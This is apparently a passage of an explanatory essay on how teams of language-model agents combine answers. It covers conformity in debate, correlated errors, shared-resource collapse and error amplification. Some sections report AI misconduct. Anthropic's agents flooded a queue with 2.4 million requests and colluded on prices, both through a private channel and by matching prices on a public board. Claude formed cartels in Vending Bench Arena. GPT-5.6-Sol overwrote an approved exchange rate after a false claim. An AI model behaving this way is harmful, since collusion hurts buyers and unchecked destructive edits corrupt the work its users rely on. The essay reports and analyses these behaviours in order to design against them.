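The argument assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons behind them. If correct reasoning persuades agents more often than incorrect reasoning, accuracy should rise. Choi and colleagues raised Qwen's average to between 82% and 84% by freezing each agent's answer as soon as it was right, but this requires already knowing the answers. Two practical versions, which pulled agents towards the previous round's majority, improved the debates but never reached the plain vote's 76.9%.

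### When discussion can correct a wrong majority

Mansuri and colleagues offer a model of when good arguments win. It uses three rates:

- $c$, how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer instead of its own;
- $a$, how often an agent that has done this also adopts the majority's answer privately;
- $\gamma$, how much more often agents that hear dissent change to the right answer than away from it.

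When only a few agents are right, their number is multiplied in each round by about

$$1 - ca + (1-c)\gamma.$$

The correct minority therefore grows only if $c$ is below the critical rate $c^* = \gamma/(\gamma + a)$. With $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the critical rate is about 55%. The minority grows by 16% a round if agents withhold 40% of their disagreements, and shrinks by 17% a round if they withhold 70%.

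Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates by comparing agents' public answers with their replies to a private query, which told the agents that nobody would see the answer. They acknowledge that the private replies may not be what a model "really" believes. Across nine models, the further a team was above its critical rate, the less discussion gained over voting. The same pattern appeared on two of three other benchmarks. On the third, dissent made agents worse on balance, so $\gamma$ was negative and speaking up more couldn't have helped.

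Agents withheld fewer disagreements when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. Forcing agents to withhold every disagreement almost eliminated the gain from discussion. Forcing them never to withhold helped only GPT-4o-mini. The other three models in that test already gave the same answers in public and in private, so withholding was not their problem.

Discussion was more useful when the model's reasoning was switched off. With reasoning on, agents were more likely to adopt a majority answer privately as well as publicly, and they tended to share facts that supported their own choice. Reasoning models herded less in the song experiment, but the two studies had different designs. Hashemi and colleagues compared different models and showed them only counts, while Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning on and off within the same model and had agents exchange facts.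 This evidence does not yet justify turning off reasoning in a working team. Requiring agents to list the facts against their answer is a less drastic precaution.

There are other reasons to expect $\gamma$ to be small. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that unanimous wrong peers pushed models off right answers much more strongly than unanimous right peers moved them off wrong ones. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to reflect before revising, did not reliably prevent the harmful changes while keeping the useful ones. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, is part of a line of research that applies the physics of majority-following to whole populations of agents. Mansuri and colleagues cite that research for the finding that a population can settle into a bad consensus stable enough to last.

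### How teams average away their best member

In the jury theorem, every voter is equally accurate. If one agent is right 90% of the time and two others 55%, their majority is right only 75% of the time, so the expert would do better alone. If the designer knows the accuracies and the errors are independent, the best rule weights each vote by $\log(p/(1-p))$. The expert's vote then has a weight of 2.2 and the others 0.2 each, so the expert's vote always determines the result.

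A team of agents can do worse than its best member even after discussing the problem. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four that talked for four rounds. In one exercise, the team had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and only one member had NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. The team's error was 79% larger than the expert's. When the researchers told the team who the expert was, the error was still 82% larger, so recognising the expert wasn't the main difficulty.

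The transcripts suggest that teams compromised with their expert instead of deferring. In one, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list, explaining that spacesuits already control temperature. Another agent praised the point but still proposed eighth place as a compromise. Teams whose members proposed more compromises made larger errors in two of the three exercises, while those that deferred to the expert made smaller ones. Larger teams, of up to eight agents, fell further behind their expert. Compromising also protected teams from sabotage. When one member was told to promote the worst possible ranking, the result barely changed.

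These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which are old and small. Pappu and colleagues also formed teams of different and mostly stronger models and gave them 100 questions from each of five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Vote, no discussion | Discussion | Discussion, told who is strongest on the question | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (broad knowledge) | 83% | 86% | 86% | 86.5% |
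| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73% | 76% | 83% | 78% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 44% | 51% | 60% | 52% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14% | 28% | 36% | 29% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 61% | 63% | 75% | 73.5% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of an imaginary selector that picks a correct member whenever there is one. Teams using ordinary discussion were within two points of the best single model on four of these benchmarks and far behind it only in mathematics. Teams usually beat the best single model when they had information about which member was strongest on each question, but a designer rarely has that information.

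Discussion beat voting on all five benchmarks here, contrary to the results in *Debate or Vote*. This is probably because *Debate or Vote* mostly used identical agents, while these teams had strong and weak members. An equal vote lets the weak members outvote the strong ones. With mixed models, the designer should first measure each one on sample questions, then either weight the votes or use the best model alone.

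### Two tests that need opposite kinds of trust

Voting fails when no voter has enough of the facts. Suppose four agents must recommend pill A or pill B. All four know the same three advantages of A, and each knows of a different serious side effect of A. Each agent weighs three advantages against one side effect and prefers A, but would choose B if it knew all four side effects. They vote unanimously for the wrong pill, and adding voters with the same kind of information doesn't help. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

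In a test of this kind that Anthropic published in August 2026, four agents discussed a decision, such as hiring someone, making an investment or buying property, and then voted for one of two options. The facts that all the agents had favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent had favoured the right one. Anthropic ran 400 episodes with each model.

Only groups of Mythos 5 agents did well, reaching a correct majority about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. That is worse than a coin toss, although a four-agent group can also tie, which doesn't count as a correct majority. The decision was easy for a single agent with all the facts. The groups failed because an agent has to notice that its own fact matters, say so, and persuade three others who already agree with each other.

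*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) introduced HiddenBench, a collection of 65 such tasks. According to the summary of its results in *Consilience* (2026), groups built from 15 models persistently failed to combine their facts, and neither model size nor general reasoning ability reliably predicted success. Stronger models did better in Anthropic's test, but they were all Claude models. A designer shouldn't assume that a strong model will be good at this without testing it.

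Splitting a group's accuracy into two rates helps show where it fails. Mansuri and colleagues measured how often agents shared enough facts to settle the question, and how often the group then answered correctly. If agents share enough facts in half the cases and the group answers correctly in 80% of those, it will be right about 40% of the time. Better reasoning can't raise that above 50%, but a form that requires every agent to list all its facts might.

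Anthropic's other experiment tested whether an agent can spot a bad source. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a situation it couldn't observe. It relied on four scripted scouts that each reported on part of the situation, such as the speed of one route. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

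The researchers compared each model with a simple policy that trusted every scout and another that excluded the liar as soon as two other scouts contradicted it. Accuracy fell as the liar lied more often. Mythos 5 stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the policy that excluded the liar.

In the scout test, the lone voice that contradicts the others is usually the liar, so the listener should doubt it. In the hidden-profile test, the lone voice has the fact that everyone else lacks, and the group should believe it. Suppose an agent accepts a lone dissenting report with probability $t$, whatever the report contains, and that such reports are true in a share $f$ of cases. It will be right with probability

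$$ft + (1-f)(1-t).$$

If $f$ is 0.9, as it might be in a hidden profile, an agent with $t = 0.8$ is right 74% of the time. If $f$ is 0.1, as with a persistent liar, the same agent is right 26% of the time. Setting $t$ to 0.2 only swaps the two results. Telling an agent to be more sceptical lowers $t$ in every situation, just as telling it to be more open raises it.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) describes the same trade-off in tests of six methods on three datasets. Methods that made a model better at resisting wrong peers made it worse at learning from right ones. The instruction that the researchers wrote to avoid this trade-off had the same problem. Models resisted peer pressure best when they could check the answer themselves.

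Checking a report makes $t$ depend on the report's content. An agent that opens the cited page can accept a true dissent and reject a false one, regardless of which is more common. Mythos 5 was the best model in both of Anthropic's tests, so some of this ability can come from the model itself. For other models, the system has to supply it by giving agents access to the original sources and a record of which agents' past reports turned out to be true.

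### A procedure for combining answers

The following steps draw on separate experiments, so a team should try them on questions with known answers before relying on them.

1. *Answer separately.* Each agent works without seeing the others' answers, and a program saves its answer before showing it anything else.
2. *Record evidence and confidence.* Each answer includes the page and passage behind it, any facts against it, and a confidence from 0 to 100%. The confidence is useful only if a trial run shows that answers marked 90% are right more often than those marked 60%.
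3. *Reveal everything together.* The program publishes all the answers at once, in random order and without a running total. The orchestrator doesn't give its own opinion beforehand.
4. *Check any reasoned dissent.* If an agent disagrees and cites evidence that the majority hasn't addressed, a checker opens the source before the vote counts. A dissent without evidence counts as one ordinary vote.
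5. *Vote if everyone had the same evidence.* When the agents differ in measured accuracy, weight the votes or take the best agent's answer.
6. *Pool the facts if they were scattered.* A program puts every agent's facts in one list, and one agent decides from the whole list. If the facts don't fit in one context or need explaining, let the agents discuss them for one or two rounds, with an instruction to state any disagreement openly.

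For the sleeping pill, suppose three agents judge whether a trial gave patients the standard dose. Two say yes and cite the abstract. The third says no and cites a table on page 7, which lists two tablets a night. A plain vote would classify the dose as standard by two to one, and a discussion might end in a note that the dose was "somewhat higher". Under this procedure, the disagreement leads to one extra check, in which an agent reads the dose in the table on page 7.

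Saving the first answers also lets the designer check whether discussion is worth the extra tokens. On a sample of questions with known answers, the designer can count how often discussion corrected a wrong group answer and how often it spoiled a right one. If it spoils as many answers as it corrects, the team can stop after the vote.

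## Preventing collapse when agents all act alike

Having agents answer separately helps only if they make different mistakes, and copies of the same model often don't. Given the same instructions and similar contexts, they tend to make similar choices even without communicating.

Anthropic repeatedly saw agents in a group make the same choices. In an early version of the game-building test, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code repository branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws scenes by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other, yet those with similar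 projects still ran into similar failures. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone loses if all do it. The agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same time, which ruined their scores.

"Collapse" can mean three things here:

- *collapse of variety*, when many agents choose the same work or the same wrong answer;
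- *collapse of a shared resource*, when they all take more than it can supply;
- *collapse of cooperation*, when they all stop cooperating at the same moment.

The degradation of models trained on text that other models generated, often called "model collapse", is a different matter.

Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in the experiment, because they will have different contexts and won't all run Claude. But a company that starts twelve copies of one model with the same instructions recreates the experiment fairly closely.

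### When agents pick the same work

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. When hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent worked on a different one. But when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then had an established compiler handle most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handle the rest, so the agents found different bugs in different files.

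Randomness in the model itself is a poor substitute. Suppose $n$ agents choose independently among $K$ tasks, with the same probabilities. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, show that the chance of their all choosing different tasks is at most

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{i}{K}\right).$$

If twelve agents each pick one of 240 papers at random, with every paper equally likely, there is about a 24% chance that at least two start on the same paper. The chance is higher with real models because they strongly favour some options over others.

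In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, two copies of a model had to take eight targets in ten steps without exchanging messages. If both chose the same target, neither got it. The researchers told the agents to work out how to divide the labour from the scene and their own role, then varied what distinguished one agent from the other. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words.

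| What distinguishes the agents | Success at temperature 0 | Success at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 11.3% |
| The labels "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% |
| The labels "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% |

The labels worked only because the agents had instructions for using them. Agents called Leader and Follower that reasoned in the ordinary way, without such instructions, succeeded 40.7% of the time. A designer should therefore give each agent a number and a rule for using it, such as "agent 7 reads papers 121 to 140", which takes almost no effort.

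When two agents had to choose different targets, shuffling the list for one of them raised the ordinary agents' success from 40.7% to 92.0%. When both had to choose the *same* target, shuffling cut their success from 96.7% to 0.7%. Shuffling therefore helps divide papers among readers but makes it harder for them to agree on which unit to use. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found across about 53,000 games that identical reasoning likewise helped copies match each other but hurt them when they had to differ. Knowing that the other player was a copy didn't help them differ. If an agent decides to take the second paper because it expects its copy to take the first, the copy makes the same decision and they both choose the second.

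Staggered starts should also help when agents are claiming tasks, because an agent that starts a minute later can see which tasks the earlier ones have claimed. They add some delay, and no published experiment seems to have measured how much they help language-model agents. When agents are judging a trial, a later start is useful only if the earlier answers stay hidden.

### How many independent agents a team is worth

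When agents judge the same question, their likeness reduces what each additional opinion adds. Let $r$ be the correlation of their errors. It is 0 when one agent's mistakes reveal nothing about another's, and 1 when the agents always make the same mistakes. If $n$ agents each make an estimate, and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of the estimates has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

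An average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ independent estimates would have variance $\sigma^2/n_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

With 100 agents and $r=0.3$, this is $100/30.7$, or about 3.3. More agents hardly change the result, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/r$.

| Correlation $r$ | 3 agents | 12 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
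|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

A team of twelve with $r=0.3$ gains far more from lowering $r$ to 0.1 than from adding 88 agents. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for votes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used it on a panel of nine models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

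Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Some sentences are ambiguous, so some "errors" may be defensible readings, but a separate test with definite answers also gave about two effective judges. Rewording the instructions or raising the temperature made no real difference, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.456. So telling the same model to answer in different words is a poor way to get a second opinion. Giving it different information is more promising. Cognition's code reviewer, for example, doesn't see the coding agent's history.

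Average correlation can also understate how often all the models fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. Neither a vote nor an orchestrator that picks one of the 67 answers can get such a problem right. Only a different kind of check, such as doing a calculation or looking at the source, can help.

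### Whether another company's model helps

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random picking is a rather low baseline. These figures are rates of agreement, so they can't be used as $r$ in the formula.

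Coming from the same company raised agreement by only about 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Later measurements of $r$ also show correlated errors across companies. Kohli found correlations of about 0.44 within companies and 0.39 between them, and the three most similar pairs each joined models from different companies. With 15 models, Chen found correlations of 0.53 within companies and 0.46 between them on a mixture of easier tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

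Still, a different model is usually better than another copy. Chen found that when the models were about equally good, a varied group with less correlated errors was more accurate than a group of copies. If the errors of copies correlate at 0.8 and those of a varied group at 0.4, then by the formula twelve copies are worth 1.2 independent agents and twelve varied agents are worth only 2.2.

Combining models that make different errors matters more than combining models from different families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another model family shared just as many errors with the model it was checking as one from the same family did. The best results came from pairing a model that was reluctant to give verdicts with one that gave them readily. Replacing the original judge with the pair whose errors were least like its own gained 10.0 points,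 while the most similar pair gained 3.0. The experiment had only six combinations, so this is suggestive at best, but *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) supports it. Teams chosen partly for making different errors beat teams chosen for accuracy alone under all four methods of combining answers, because the most accurate models tended to be the most alike.

The same pattern appears in software. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote many versions of the same program. The failures clustered in a few kinds of bug that recurred across agents and programming languages, but three versions voting together were still more reliable on average than one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a drop from about 387 failures to 131 with this kind of voting. It also cites an experiment in which combining models gained less than half of what would be expected if their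 errors were independent.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* recommends that the model monitoring a group of agents come from a different family, because something in a shared environment could make all copies of one model misbehave at once. This is a sensible default, but the designer should also measure whether the monitor makes different mistakes from the agents. About 200 questions with known answers are enough for a first estimate. Each model gets a 1 for every wrong answer and a 0 for every right one, and $r$ is the correlation between two models' scores.

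### When mixing models costs more than it gains

Adding variety often means adding weaker models. Suppose three copies of a model are each right 85% of the time and always agree, so their vote is also right 85% of the time. The designer then replaces two of the copies with weaker models, and all three models' errors are independent.

| Accuracy of the two weaker models | Majority vote of the three | At least one of the three is right |
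|---|---|---|
| 65% | 80.9% | 98.2% |
| 70% | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| 75% | 88.1% | 99.1% |

For a vote to match the strongest model alone, the weaker models must be right more than about 70% of the time. Real models' errors are correlated, so the actual threshold is higher. Kohli's panel became 1.3 points more accurate after the removal of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which made errors very similar to those of two other members. Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single one on tasks with checkable answers.

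The last column is much higher because it assumes a checker that always recognises a right answer. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) uses this difference to explain two conflicting results: mixed teams beat any single model in one, and copies of one strong model beat mixed teams in the other. In the paper's model, variety hurts when answers are selected poorly and helps when they are selected well. A designer who can only choose answers by vote should mix models of nearly equal accuracy. A weaker model is more useful when tests or source documents can show which of its suggestions are right.

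### A queue with 2.4 million requests

Agents that compete for a limited resource can exhaust it without intending to. In one experiment, Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and soon wrote background programs that submitted job requests 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

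A simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose twelve agents send equal numbers of requests, and the system picks among the requests at random. Each agent gets 1/12 of the slots, or 8.3%. If one agent doubles its requests, its share rises to 2/13, or 15.4%. But copies of one model are likely to do this at about the same time. Once all twelve have doubled their requests, each is back to 8.3%, the system has twice the traffic, and each agent has the same incentive to double again. People might also behave this way, and Anthropic didn't test a mixed group, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the agents' similarity from the effect of the incentive.

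Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but adds that its success depends on the agents' instructions and motivation. It is safer to design the system so that agents gain nothing by repeating a request. A central queue can hold one open request per agent, serve requests in order of arrival, and notify each agent when its turn comes. Twelve agents can then have at most twelve requests waiting. However, all the agents stop if the queue breaks.

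Quotas are simpler than a central queue. If a publisher allows 60 downloads an hour, each of the twelve reading agents could have five. But an agent that needs none wastes its share, which a queue would give to another agent.

If neither is available, a program can wait a random time before each request, and wait longer after each refusal. Twelve requests spread over a minute arrive every five seconds on average, instead of all at once. A random number generator should choose the delay, because copies of an agent that choose their own delays may choose the same one.

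Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found that random choices could protect a resource better than the agents' reasoning did. In each round, three or four agents decided separately whether to use a resource that could serve one or two of them. If each had used it with probability $C/N$, where $C$ is the capacity and $N$ the number of agents, they would have overloaded it in about 26% to 31% of rounds. Groups of smaller models overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds and groups of larger ones in 72.5%, probably because the agents saw the same history and drew similar conclusions from it. The models are now old, and the runs with large and small models differed in other ways, so the difference between the two groups is weak evidence that larger models are worse.

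The bracket in the effective-number formula also measures this effect. If each of $n$ agents uses a service with probability $p$, and their decisions have correlation $r$, the variance of the number of users is

$$np(1-p)\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

With 100 agents and $p=0.5$, the service has 50 users on average. The standard deviation is 5 if the agents decide independently, but almost 28 if their decisions are correlated with $r=0.3$. Independent agents would almost never exceed a capacity of 65 users, but correlated agents often would.

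Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied crashes and other extreme events in simulated economies, markets and social networks. Agents tended to raise or lower the risk together, but a few usually contributed most of it. Limits on each agent are therefore useful even when total demand looks normal.

### Resources that need time to recover

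Some resources recover only if users leave enough behind. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left after each month's catch double by the next month. Five agents can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If the lake starts full and each agent takes 12, it has 80 tonnes in the second month and 40 in the third, which is less than the 60 they want.

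GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, put groups of agents in situations like this involving a fishery, a pasture and pollution. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, and that the others failed mostly because they did not work out the long-term consequences of their choices.

Newer models can still exhaust a shared resource. Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim with five copies of Qwen3.5-35B and no communication. With ordinary reasoning, the resource lasted about three of the twelve rounds on average (26.5%). Asking the agents to predict each other's choices raised this only to 32.2%, because an agent that expects the others to take a lot has a reason to take a lot first. When the agents instead had to work out a division from the shared situation, the resource lasted about ten rounds (85.2%). Without the instruction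 to consider who owned what, the agents divided up the whole stock instead of the amount that could grow back, and the figure fell to 58.1%. A quota must therefore both limit the total catch to what the resource can replace and divide that catch fairly.

Better reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which better reasoning failed to produce cooperation. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes a test in which reasoning models were more likely to avoid punishing others at their own expense and to benefit from others' contributions without making their own.

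Letting agents write their own rules is also risky. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), agents sharing a fishery wrote rules as short programs and voted on them, but they voted down rules that would have saved the group. Longer reasoning and a reserve stocked in advance each helped somewhat. If a team has one owner, the owner should set the quota and have a program enforce it.

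### Price-fixing without an agreement

Agents that act alike can also cooperate in ways that harm people outside the group. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents acted as sellers with identical wholesale costs, and told each to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such a market, known as Bertrand competition, buyers choose the cheapest seller, so competition pushes the price down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

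Sellers can profit from matching each other's prices even without an agreement. If three sellers charge the same price and share a profit of 30 a round, each earns 10. A seller that slightly undercuts the others earns almost 30 once, but nothing afterwards if they respond by cutting their prices to cost. Matching therefore earns more when more than three rounds remain. Copies of one model can each reach this conclusion and expect the others to do the same.

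The agents' similarity may not be the only cause, since Anthropic's game had no mixed group for comparison. Anderson reports that Claude also formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed the cartels to training on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8 after the company removed that training.

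A buyer that uses agents to obtain competing offers should collect the bids separately and keep them hidden until all are in. This removes the public prices that Anthropic's agents were matching, though Anthropic didn't test it. An estimate of the sellers' costs also helps, because identical bids well above cost are a warning even when the logs contain no messages about prices.

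## Keeping one agent's error from spoiling the result

Agents that make different mistakes can still ruin each other's work if each one builds on what the last one produced. Suppose a job has twenty steps, each step depends on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. The whole job then succeeds in 36% of runs ($0.95^{20}$). A checker that catches and repairs 80% of the errors cuts the error rate per step from 5% to 1% and raises the success rate to 82% ($0.99^{20}$).

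The 240 papers on the sleeping pill don't form a chain, so errors add up but don't spread from one paper to the next. If the readers get 2% of the numbers wrong, the table will contain 4.8 wrong numbers on average, and the same checker would reduce that to about one. An average of 240 numbers can tolerate that. A result that needed every number to be right would fail 99% of the time without the checker and 62% of the time with it.

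These figures assume that errors are independent, that every repair is correct, and that the checker raises no false alarms. Dropping any one of these assumptions costs a lot in the twenty-step job:

| Checker | All twenty steps right |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Catches and repairs 80% of errors | 82% |
| Shares the worker's misreading in 30% of errors and catches 80% of the rest | 64% |
| Catches 80%, but only half of the repairs are correct | 54% |
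| Catches and repairs 80%, but also rejects 5% of correct steps, and the worker then spoils a third of those | 59% |

### What false alarms cost

The last row of the table concerns a real problem, because agents do spoil correct work when told it is wrong. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested this with false accusations. In one case, a file held the approved dollar-to-euro rate of 0.92, and a message claimed the rate had moved to 0.88. GPT-5.6-Sol immediately had another agent change the file, and a replay of 100 items then mispriced every item in euros. The model made destructive corrections of this kind in 35% of runs.

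Now suppose the checker of the sleeping-pill table wrongly rejects 5% of the correct numbers. It will raise about twelve false alarms and catch fewer than four real errors, so three out of four rejections are mistaken. If the readers then spoil 35% of the wrongly rejected numbers, they add about four new errors, and the table ends up with about five wrong numbers, slightly more than it would have with no checker.

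The 35% comes from a very different task, so the exact total means little. But whenever errors are rare, most of even a fairly good checker's rejections will be false alarms. A rejection should therefore trigger a fresh reading of the paper by an agent that hasn't seen either number, rather than change the table by itself.

### What the figure of 17.2 measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralised teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures can't be ratios of task failure rates, because single agents in the study failed 53.4% of their tasks, and even a team that failed every task would fail less than twice as often.

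The study defines error amplification in two ways. The task-level version is a ratio of failure rates,

$$A_{\text{task}} = \frac{E_{\text{team}}}{E_{\text{single}}},$$

where $E$ is the share of tasks that end in failure. By this measure, the factor is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams, for example, failed 63.0% of tasks overall, which is 1.18 times the single agent's rate.

The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 come from the trace-level version, which uses the tokens in the recorded runs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures between agents cause. This definition is hard to reconcile with another finding by Kim and colleagues, that independent teams had no coordination failures because their workers have nothing to coordinate.

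The trace-level measure also had no clear effect on performance in the study's own regression, either by itself ($p = 0.658$) or in combination with the number of tools ($p = 0.332$). It did have a significant effect in combination with the single agent's score ($p = 0.022$): high amplification did more harm on tasks where one agent was already good. However, the measure has only one value for each arrangement, which the regression applies to all six benchmarks. The regression therefore can't easily separate error amplification from other differences between the arrangements, and 17.2 shouldn't be read as a loss of performance.

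The study's breakdown of error types is more useful to a designer. With an orchestrator, agents left out facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with a baseline of 15.8–25.2%. Numerical errors fell much less, to 18.3% from a baseline of 20.9–24.1%. This makes sense if the orchestrator mainly compares reports. It can detect that a dose is missing from a report, but it would have to open the source paper to check whether 21 minutes should be 12.

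### A limit on amplification

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives an upper limit on amplification in the sense of failure rates. Suppose $n$ agents each do one part of a job, each part is wrong with probability $p$ independently of the others, and a single wrong part spoils the whole. The team then fails with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n \le np.$$

Dividing by $p$, one agent's error rate on one part, gives an amplification of at most $n$. If a central checker catches a share $d$ of the errors, each part is wrong with probability $p(1-d)$, and the limit falls to $n(1-d)$.

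In Banu's example, three agents each write part of a software change, and each has a 10% error rate. Without a check, the change is faulty 27.1% of the time, which is 2.71 times the error rate of one agent. A reviewer that catches half the errors reduces this to 14.3%, or 1.43 times the error rate of one agent.

The "single agent" in this comparison does only one of the three parts. An agent that wrote all three, with the same error rate on each, would also fail 27.1% of the time, so the bound describes the effect of having more work to get wrong, whoever does it. Banu also warns against treating Kim and colleagues' figures as estimates of $n$ or $d$. Most of their teams had three workers, for which the bound is 3, so their figure of 17.2 must measure something else.

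### A million steps without an error

If a job has far more than twenty steps, catching 80% of errors isn't nearly enough. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that completed 1,048,575 dependent steps correctly. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20}-1$ moves.

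MAKER gives each move to a new agent, which makes a single model call. The agent receives a written strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Other agents answer the same question independently. The system collects answers until one is $k$ votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next step.

Suppose each vote is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the step with probability

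$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

For $s$ steps in a row, this probability is raised to the power $s$. The table shows the result for a million steps when each vote is right 99% of the time.

| Lead required ($k$) | Errors per step | Million steps all right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no contest) | 1 in 100 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% | 3.1 |
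| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.1 |

Raising the required lead by one vote at each step increases the chance of a perfect run from 36% to 99%, because each additional vote in the lead makes an error about 99 times rarer. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The average number of votes per step is about $k/(2p-1)$, where $k$ is the required lead and $p$ is the chance that a vote is correct. Less accurate models therefore need more votes, and voting stops working when $p$ falls to one half.

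In the actual run, Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model, with $k = 3$. This value of $k$ was enough because the model's error rate on these tiny steps was on the order of one in a thousand, well below the 1% in the table.

Keeping the steps small matters as much as voting. If each agent had to produce $m$ moves before a vote, two agents would produce the same correct sequence less often, and the cost per move would rise by a factor of $1/p^{m-1}$, where $p$ is the accuracy on a single move. At 99% accuracy, that factor is about 1.09 for ten moves, 2.7 for a hundred, and 23,000 for a thousand.

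Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, apparently because the model had become confused. This hardly changed the average error rate, since long answers were rare, but it reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. Such steps are dangerous because the formula assumes that a second vote is as likely to be right as the first. One step still took 18 rounds of voting.

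### Which tasks allow such steps

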